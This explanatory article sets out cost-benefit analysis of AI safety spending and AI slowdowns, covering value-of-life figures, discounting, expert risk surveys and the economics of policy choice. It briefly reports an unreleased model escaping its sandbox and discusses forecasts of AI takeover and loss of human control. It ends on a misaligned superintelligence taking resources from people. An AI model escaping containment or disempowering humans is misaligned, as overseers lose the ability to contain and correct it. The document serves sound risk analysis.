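# Cost-benefit analysis of AI safety spending and AI slowdowns

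## What a cost-benefit case for AI safety has to show

A cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's expected benefits with its expected costs in one unit, usually money, to see whether the policy is worth adopting and at what scale. US agencies routinely do this for road safety and pollution rules. Economists and philosophers have applied the same method to the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills most or all people or permanently removes human control. Studies define catastrophe differently, which affects their estimates.

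Cost-benefit analysis can inform two separate decisions. One is whether a society should spend money on safety while AI development continues, for instance on testing, security or alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). The other is whether it should slow AI development down. A slowdown is any policy that makes AI capabilities arrive later, and a pause is a slowdown that stops capability gains for a time.

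Money spent on AI safety can't be spent on other things. A slowdown may need hardly any public money, but it delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a slowdown would mean more deaths like his father's, but he still asks for one.

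A good case for spending on AI safety does not by itself justify slowing AI down. The Stanford economist Charles Jones treats the two questions separately. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to invest in making it less dangerous. In an earlier paper, he asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year.

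### Why both decisions are live in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). By then, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In November Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

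The US government has been unwilling to slow AI development. President Trump rejected the idea in September, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to competition with China for leadership in AI. Congress may be more willing to act. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

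### The basic test

For either decision, the core of the analysis fits on one line:

**Net benefit = (fall in probability × value of what would be lost) ÷ (1 + r)^t − cost**

The fall in probability is how much the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the analyst gives later benefits less weight, and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. The cost of a slowdown has to include the value of delayed benefits. A policy passes if the result is above zero.

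To value what a catastrophe would destroy, analysts start from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists estimate from surveys and from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk.

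Jones uses the VSL to estimate how much avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth. At $10 million a life, it is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than US output per person of about $85,000 a year. Jones points out that the two figures are not quite comparable, because output is a yearly flow and the $100,000 buys protection for all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. But even spread over 10 to 20 years, the payment would be roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

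Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, run the whole test on a real list of policies. They ask whether the US government should fund a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they count as a catastrophe any event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their cautious version goes like this:

1. The package costs $400 billion and lowers the probability of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage point.
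2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 point.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 deaths avoided in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
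5. If the government pays everything up front and the benefit comes only after ten years, a 7 percent discount rate brings this down to $646 billion.

Subtracting the cost leaves a net benefit of $246 billion, and the package passes.

### A large loss is not enough

At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, more than a century of US output. The formula multiplies the loss of those lives by how much a policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, so a policy that doesn't change the probability has zero benefit, however large the loss.

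The $100,000 needs the same correction, because it is what a person would pay to remove the whole 1 percent risk. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $10,000 to that person, and one that produces research nobody uses is worth nothing. Jones therefore multiplies by effectiveness. In about a third of the simulations of his spending model, the best budget is zero because the risk is small, money does little to reduce it, or both.

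Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, and that with the right choices they can make the risks "very small". He objects to people who treat AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds. If the odds were fixed, no amount of safety work could pass a cost-benefit test, and the only question would be whether to build AI at all. His claim that the odds can change is hard to dispute, since developers can be more or less careful. But "very small" is a forecast by the head of a company that sells the technology, and a cost-benefit analysis requires a number instead.

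Time gained through a slowdown also has to change something. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the point to Fortune (2026) about the pauses of this summer: companies need to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and he thought those controls still seemed to be missing. If everybody waits six weeks and then trains the same model in the same way, the catastrophe has the same probability and merely a later date. (The weeks of life in between are worth something, though far less than the catastrophe averted.)

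### The baseline

A fall in probability has to be measured against a baseline, which is what would happen without the policy. A badly chosen baseline can make the analysis wrong even if every other number is right.

For safety spending, the baseline includes the safety work that companies would do anyway. Jones instead measures from a world with no mitigation, so he estimates a total budget. The extra amount to spend is that total minus what companies and governments already spend.

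A cost-benefit case for a slowdown has to account for rivals who may not slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US developers are usually a few months apart at most and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. That is a fair description of how far the delay sets Anthropic back relative to its competitors. But if a competitor does not wait, the world may get the next level of capability at nearly the same date as it would have without the pause. An analyst who assumed that Anthropic's six-week pause delays the whole world by six weeks would overstate both the safety gained and the cures and income postponed.

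Voluntary action changes the baseline too. If a company has already decided to wait until January, a law requiring it to wait until then adds no benefit in that company's case. The law's benefit would have to come from companies that would otherwise have gone ahead.

### Ratios, totals and the last dollar

Analysts often report a benefit-cost ratio, the benefits divided by the costs. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious version, it is 646 ÷ 400, or about 1.6. They think 0.5 point is a better estimate of the fall in risk than 0.1, and using it raises the ratio above 5. The ratio rises above 20 if they also use the Transportation Department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate.

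A benefit-cost ratio measures value per dollar, so a programme with a higher ratio can still have a smaller net benefit. A $10 billion programme with a ratio of 20 has a net benefit of $190 billion, while the $400 billion package, with a ratio of 1.6, has a net benefit of $246 billion.

A package can also be worth its total cost while including spending that is not. Suppose the first $100 billion of the package achieved 0.08 of the 0.1 point, and the other $300 billion achieved the remaining 0.02. The package as a whole would still pass, but the last $300 billion would bring benefits of only about $129 billion, so the government would do better to stop at $100 billion. To decide how much to spend, one needs to know the marginal benefit, which is the benefit from the next dollar spent, rather than the total benefit.

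AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest goes on pandemics. This matters when people cite the chapter in discussions of AI, because its ratios are for the whole package. AI safety alone could be a much better or a much worse buy than the average.

Setting benefits equal to costs in the formula gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would cover the cost. On the cautious inputs above, it is about 0.06 percentage points for the $400 billion package and about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000, for $10 billion of AI work. Most people who take the risk seriously at all would probably accept that $10 billion could reduce it by that much, but the claim still needs an argument.

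### Whose benefits count

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, because they are testing a US policy by the standards US agencies use. They then consider counting only Americans who are already alive. That group would receive about 80 percent of the life-years saved, and those life-years are worth some $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Jones's main calculation also gives future generations no weight.

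Whether a measure passes a cost-benefit test can depend on how many countries are counted. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 point would fail for the United States alone. It could easily pass for a coalition of countries that split the bill, since the same reduction in risk would protect all their citizens.

Costs need the same care. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). When a customer leaves for a rival, shareholders bear a loss, but for society it is mostly a transfer from one company to another. The analyst should leave out that transfer and count only what customers lose by getting a worse product or getting it later.

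### From a hazard to a probability

Some studies state risk as a probability over a period, such as 1 percent over a decade. Others, especially those on slowdowns, use a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Converting between the two is simple, but adding up the monthly hazards is the wrong way to do it.

Take a hazard of 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. The probability of catastrophe within the year is what remains, about 11 percent. In general, for a constant hazard h over n periods:

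**Probability = 1 − (1 − h)^n**

Multiplying a 1% monthly hazard by 12 gives a one-year probability of 12%, close to the correct 11.4%. Over five years, the same method gives 60%, when the correct answer is 45%. A policy that halved the monthly hazard for a year would lower that year's probability from 11.4% to 5.8%, and the net-benefit formula uses this difference of about 5.5 percentage points.

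Shulman and Thornley use the conversion in the other direction. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk of catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17 percent or more over a century, then calculate that a constant risk of 1.85 percent per decade would produce that total. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the risk is the same in every decade. They note that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, in which case the risk this decade is lower.

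### What the analyst has to supply

The inputs to these two calculations differ a good deal in how much evidence stands behind them.

| Input | Shulman and Thornley | Jones | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without the policy | 1.85% over a decade, three sources of risk | 1% over about a decade, AI only | Judgment |
| What the policy does to it | Falls by 0.1 point, or 0.5 on their best estimate | Spending can remove at most half; one year's entire GDP would remove half of that | Judgment |
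| Value of a statistical life | $7 million to $11.8 million | $10 million | Measured, but for small risks |
| Discount rate | 3% to 7% a year | About 1% a year | Official convention, or the modeller's choice |
| Cost | Under $400 billion | The unknown to solve for | Budget requests and rough estimates |
| Population and output | 330 million people | $85,000 a person | Measured |

The case for a slowdown also requires estimates of when capabilities would otherwise have arrived, how much income and health people would lose for each month without them, how much safety researchers would get done in that time, and whether rivals would slow down too. Nearly all of these estimates are judgments.

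The judgments also affect the result most. Raising the value of a life from the bottom to the top of the Transportation Department's range, $7 million to $16.5 million, multiplies the benefit by about 2.4. Cutting the discount rate from 7 percent to 3 multiplies a benefit ten years away by about 1.5. Raising the assumed fall in the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 percentage points to 0.5 multiplies the benefit by five, and Shulman and Thornley make that increase on their own judgment. They defend the lower figure with a thought experiment about a great many worlds that match what we know of ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. They call this a low bar and think it plausible that the package clears it, but they grant that a full defence would need more detail than they had room for.

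## Valuing lives when everyone is at risk at once

The value of a statistical life has more data behind it than any other input to a cost-benefit test. But the data come from small risks that people face individually, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a larger risk that everyone faces at once. Some of these differences make the usual figure too high for this use, and others make it too low.

### How economists estimate the VSL

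Most US estimates come from wages. Economists compare jobs that need similar skills but differ in danger, and work out how much extra employers pay for the danger. If workers in the riskier job face an extra 2-in-10,000 chance of dying each year and earn $2,000 more, they are accepting $10 million per expected death. Other studies look at what people pay for bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. Researchers also survey people about what they would pay for a lower risk, and European agencies tend to rely on these surveys, as Shulman and Thornley note. The change in risk is tiny in all of this work, often about 1 in 10,000 over a year.

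The Transportation Department's main VSL for 2021 was $11.8 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's central figure for that year was about $12.2 million, and the Department of Health and Human Services' was about $12.1 million. These values rise with inflation and real incomes, so the 2026 figures should be higher, and the $10 million that Jones uses is on the low side.

Estimates from single studies vary more than the agencies' figures do. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) cites one study, based on airbag rules and used-car prices, that found a median of $9 million to $11 million. Another, based on the bonuses that persuade soldiers to re-enlist, found only $3 million to $4 million. Soldiers may mind danger less than most people do. Wage studies in general have this problem, because the people who take dangerous jobs are probably those who require the least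 extra pay to do so.

### Income sets a ceiling

Analysts usually value a risk of death by multiplying the VSL by the size of the risk. Jones gets $100,000 for a 1 percent risk this way, and the same method gives $2 million for a 20 percent risk. But Martin and Pindyck roughly estimate that the average American consumes only about $1.6 million in a lifetime (40 years at $41,000). For risks above 16 percent, the method therefore implies that people would pay more than they will ever consume.

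Willingness to pay therefore has to grow more slowly than the risk. How much more slowly depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer. Martin and Pindyck treat a death as equivalent to a large fall in one person's consumption, and choose the size of the fall so that the model reproduces the observed VSL at small risks. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption, about the average estimate, and curvature is 2, a death is as bad as losing 87.5 percent of one's consumption.

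They then ask how large a fall in everybody's consumption would be as bad as an event that kills a given share of the population. The same formula gives the most that a person would pay to remove a personal risk of death, p:

**Share of consumption = 1 − [1 + s(η − 1)p]^(1/(1 − η))**

Here s is the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption and η (eta) is the curvature of utility. Setting s at 7 gives these results:

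| Risk of death removed | Straight line | Curvature of 2 | Curvature of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% of consumption | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% | 56% |

The correction is small for the published AI calculations covered so far. Jones's $100,000 would fall by 7 to 12 percent, depending on the curvature. Shulman and Thornley's package cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, and the straight-line estimate is almost exact for a change that small. The ceiling matters to someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more and wants to value removing all of it, because the straight-line estimate is then roughly double the correct value.

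Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the whole US population gives a total of $3,300 trillion. Martin and Pindyck get a similar total, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. They accept that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake.

The VSL is far higher than the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death. Hugonnier and colleagues, whom Martin and Pindyck cite, used data on health spending to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million, but estimated that a person would pay at most $447,000 "at gunpoint". Martin and Pindyck write that people might pay much more than the VSL to escape certain death. This is hard to reconcile with the gunpoint estimate, or with the fact that people can't pay more than they have or can borrow.

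### When heirs die too

In ordinary life, money keeps some of its value after its owner dies, because somebody inherits it. The definition of the VSL takes account of this:

**VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ expected value of an extra dollar**

"Utility if dead" covers the good that a person's money does for heirs. A catastrophe that also kills the heirs removes that good, which raises the VSL in two ways. The top of the fraction gets bigger, and the bottom gets smaller because an extra dollar is now worth something only if its owner survives.

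The second change is to divide the VSL by the chance of survival, assuming that money is worthless after a catastrophe. This raises the VSL by about 1 percent if the background risk is 1 percent, and by 25 percent if the risk is 20 percent. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. A person who will probably die has less reason to hold on to money. The effect applies to a policy that cuts the risk from 20 percent to 19 percent. The income ceiling hardly matters for such a policy because it removes only one percentage point of risk.

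Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the rest of what people would lose. A worker considering a dangerous job knows that if he dies, his children, town and trade will survive him. The wage he asks for therefore doesn't measure what he would pay to keep all of them from ending at once. Most people would surely pay something for that, so the ordinary VSL is too low on this count.

Martin and Pindyck do not capture this. They add up losses person by person, so an event that kills everyone counts as 25 times as bad as one that kills 4 percent, with nothing extra for the fact that no one is left. An analyst who wanted to add something would have to avoid double counting, since the children's own VSLs are already in the total. (People who would never be born are a separate matter, which depends on how much weight future people get.)

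The manner of death can also raise the VSL. The Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest that deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics also warrant a higher VSL. Whether deaths caused by AI do depends on how the AI kills people, since sudden deaths would not warrant the increase.

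### Rich and poor countries

Richer people pay more to avoid the same risk, so the VSL differs between countries. Economists disagree about how much it rises with income. Martin and Pindyck assume that it rises in proportion to wealth, but they also cite estimates that a 10 percent rise in income raises the VSL by only 5 to 6 percent. They add that Louis Kaplow showed such a weak link to be inconsistent with a curvature above 1, which is usually assumed in macroeconomics and finance.

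The disagreement makes a big difference to a worldwide total. If the US VSL is $10 million and the VSL is proportional to income, a life in a country with a tenth of US income is valued at $1 million. With the weaker link, it is valued at $2.5 million to $3.2 million.

Using the US figure for all of the world's roughly 8 billion people gives $80,000 trillion, about 700 years of world output. Adjusting for income lowers the total a lot, but it also counts a poor person's death for less than a rich person's. That is defensible for estimating how much Nigeria would be willing to contribute to a joint safety programme, because this depends on Nigerians' willingness to pay. But willingness to pay is a poor guide to how bad the deaths of Nigerians would be.

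The main calculations avoid the issue. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans, and Martin and Pindyck assume that everyone consumes the same amount.

### Passing the test alone is not enough

Governments also have limited money to spend across risks. A government that faces dangerous AI, pandemics and nuclear war might do a separate cost-benefit test of a policy for each risk and adopt every policy that passes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can be a mistake when the policies are large. They define a catastrophe as an event that sharply cuts consumption across the whole economy but kills no one.

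Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will both happen at a known later date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and later. With a curvature of 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1 ÷ consumption now and 1 ÷ consumption later, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
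|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each policy passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other remains a threat, and averting it costs only 35 percent. Averting both is also better than averting neither, but the best choice is to avert only one.

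The reason is that society would pay 60 percent to avert both catastrophes, rather than 80. After the first payment people are poorer, so the next payment hurts more. They also expect a richer future, so the remaining catastrophe would hurt less. Once society has paid to avert one, it would give up at most 33 percent of what is left to avert the other, less than the 35 percent it costs.

Martin and Pindyck turn this into a general rule, which they sum up as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert the willingness to pay for each policy, w, and its cost, τ (tau), into units of utility:

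**B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1**

The best set of policies is the one that makes this score as large as possible:

**Score = (1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)**

So if society is going to avert one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a policy against another is worth adding only if its ratio of B to K exceeds 1 + B₁. In the example, B is 0.67 and K is 0.54, so the ratio is 1.24. That would justify the policy if there were only one catastrophe, but the second policy needs a ratio above 1.67.

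Addressing threats in order of severity does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, one policy is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while two smaller policies are each worth three-eighths and cost a fifth. The two smaller policies together do best, scoring 1.41, compared with 1.37 for all three and 1.33 for the large one alone. So even if AI were the largest threat, it should not automatically be funded first.

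Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, not including AI, using inputs they call rough and partly speculative. Each threat would cost between 1 and 4 percent of consumption to avert, and each is worth averting when considered alone. At a curvature of 2, the best plan averts five of them and leaves out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At a curvature of 4, it averts climate catastrophe but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

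All of this depends on how much the policies cost. Averting all seven catastrophes would take about 16 percent of consumption permanently. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion a year, about 0.14 percent of US output, and at that scale testing policies one by one is fine as long as there aren't too many of them. Jones's figures of 5 to 10 percent of income a year are large enough for the interaction between policies to matter. A country that spent that much on AI safety should be more selective about its other programmes, and it should spend less on AI safety if it already spends heavily on pandemics. When the curvature is exactly 1, however, the one-by-one test gives the right answer at any scale.

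### Adding deaths to the model

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* extends the model to events that kill people without changing survivors' consumption. Its main example is a pandemic that occurs once every 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population, with each death valued at seven times lifetime consumption. Martin and Pindyck find that society would give up about 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate this threat. If pandemics came twice as often and economic slumps also did more damage over time, the figure would be 18 percent.

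They then cut the VSL to two or three times lifetime consumption, to answer the objection that the usual value is too high for mass deaths. Willingness to pay is still 4 to 9 percent of consumption across their two scenarios, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. Their conclusion that the country should spend more on pandemics doesn't depend on a high VSL.

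In the model, the threat of pandemics makes society willing to pay more to prevent economic slumps, and accounts for about 13 percent of what it would pay. This result does not carry over to extinction, because it depends on treating the dead as if they were living on a small fraction of their old consumption, where any further cut is very painful. That might be an acceptable description of heirs living on a small estate, but a slump hurts no one if everyone is dead. A risk of extinction should make it slightly less worthwhile to protect the economy of 2050, because there may be nobody alive to benefit.

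### Pricing extinction directly

Some authors skip willingness to pay and put a price on extinction itself. In a study for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) ranked published scenarios of losing control over AI by their economic impact. They priced extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of two estimates.

In 2004, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, assuming a value of $50,000 per life. These figures imply 12 billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive. The value per life is very low compared with a VSL of $10 million, which is 200 times as high, so it leaves out nearly all of the value that Americans place on their own survival. Posner's figure can still serve as a floor, since a policy that passes a cost-benefit test at $50,000 per life would also pass at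 any higher value.

The other estimate is the total wealth of the world, about $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost if humans died out. But wealth leaves out people's future earnings from work and everything they enjoy that has no price, and someone with no assets adds nothing to the total. World output is about $111 trillion a year, so the estimated loss from extinction is less than four and a half years of production. It is also only about 34 times the loss in the same study's pandemic scenario, which is based on the cost of Covid-19.

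The two estimates are fairly close, but that isn't evidence that either is right. One multiplies an assumed price by a number of people, and the other adds up asset values. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy for severity. The resulting errors matter little for their purpose, because they plot the scenarios on a logarithmic scale of 0 to 100, where a tenfold mistake moves a scenario by about 7 points, but in a cost-benefit test the same mistake would change the benefit tenfold.

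Suppose that a $400 billion programme lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, with the benefit arriving after ten years and a discount rate of 7 percent:

| Price of extinction | Total | Value of the programme's benefit | Passes at $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each American, nobody else counted | $3,300 trillion | $1,680 billion | Yes |
| Posner | $600 trillion | $305 billion | No |
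| World wealth | $487 trillion | $248 billion | No |

The totals for Posner and for world wealth cover all of humanity, yet they are far below the total for Americans alone. The American total is more than Americans could ever pay, but the programme doesn't require them to pay it. It cuts each American's risk by 1 in 1,000, which is only ten times the change in risk typical in wage studies and surveys. For a cut of that size, the income ceiling lowers the benefit by only about 1 percent.

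## Estimating the risk and how far safety work reduces it

Besides a value for the lives at stake, the net-benefit formula requires an estimate of how much a policy would lower the probability of catastrophe. This depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the policy and what share of that risk the policy would remove. Thousands of people have estimated the likelihood, but there is very little evidence on how much of the risk any policy would remove.

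### Where the probabilities come from

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Its sample of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals has varied from 352 in 2016 to 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the most quoted question, respondents estimate how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói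 félnek* (2026).

Forecasting tournaments give people more time and usually produce lower risk estimates. In 2022, over 200 people spent four months on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They included experts in the subject and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. In the results listed in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, the superforecasters put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent, and the experts put it at 12 percent. Catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

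The tournament's organiser now surveys a standing panel of experts, LEAP. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they gave a 10 percent chance that AI causes more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards.

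Individuals have given numbers too. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

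In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much higher figure, a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control during a full-speed "takeoff". Takeoff is the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects it to last 18 months if nobody slows down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds on this example.

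| Who answered | When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
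| AI risk experts | Published 2026 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, no added safeguards | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 10% |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | Irreversible loss of human control | 18-month takeoff | 75% |

Other warnings come without a number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most national security experts in its survey put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate to pursue AI leadership. An analyst can't use that finding without knowing how much risk the experts would tolerate.

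### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

Four of the estimates in the table are 10 percent, but no two of them describe the same event over the same period. Hinton's is the chance that everyone is dead within ten years. The AI risk experts' estimate covers events that could cause $100 billion in losses and no deaths. Their definition also covers 1 million deaths, which would be 100 times as bad as $100 billion in losses if each death is valued at $10 million.

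Converting the estimates to the same period makes them slightly easier to compare. A 10 percent chance over ten years is a constant hazard of about 0.09 percent a month, while 75 percent over 18 months is about 7.4 percent a month, more than 80 times as high. But the 75 percent applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. Someone who put the chance of such a takeoff in the next decade at 1 in 5 would get 0.2 × 75% = 15%, plus whatever risk there is without a takeoff. That is much closer to Hinton's figure, though the 15 percent includes loss of control as well as death.

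The choice of average matters even within one survey. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in December 2024, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. The mean was almost twice the median because some answers were very high. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so an analyst who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. The median is safer if some high answers are careless.

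### How far to trust them

Small changes in wording can affect the answers. AI Impacts checks for this by randomly assigning different versions of its question, and in 2023 the three versions all had medians of 5 or 10 percent, according to its *FAQ*. Other comparisons are less reassuring. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5 percent in 2022, compared with 2 percent in a similar survey with different wording.

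The effect can be far larger when probabilities are small. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

Survey estimates also depend on who answers. About 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, as Portfolio explains. People who work on AI risk presumably chose to do so because they think it is serious. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the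 field can achieve. Asked a slightly different version of the same question, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of about 50 percent, three times the researchers' 2023 mean.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the researchers' median adds little independent support, because language models learn from human writing, which includes these surveys and the arguments about them.

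Nobody can check the forecasts of catastrophe yet, but forecasts of AI progress offer some evidence of how reliable the forecasters are. AI Impacts asks AI researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Each new survey gave an earlier date, which suggests that the researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. In 2024 they also said that machines could automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their date for every task, so they can't have been very sure what they were predicting.

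Superforecasters may have given low estimates of risk in 2022 partly because they expected AI to progress slowly, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts did on at least one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030.

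People who underestimate AI progress probably underestimate its risk as well. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. If we assume these are the only two possibilities, a 20 percent chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 1.8 percent, and a 60 percent chance gives 3.4 percent. However, an accurate forecast of AI progress doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of its dangers.

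The latest AI Impacts data are also nearly two years old. In December 2024, 34 percent of researchers preferred slower AI development. In November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys are not directly comparable, but the 10 percent median may no longer reflect current opinion.

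### Would a misaligned superintelligence harm people?

Many of the higher estimates assume that an AI far more capable than people, with goals of its own, would kill or disempower them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that it might have good reasons not to. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it will buy it if governments can punish theft severely enough.

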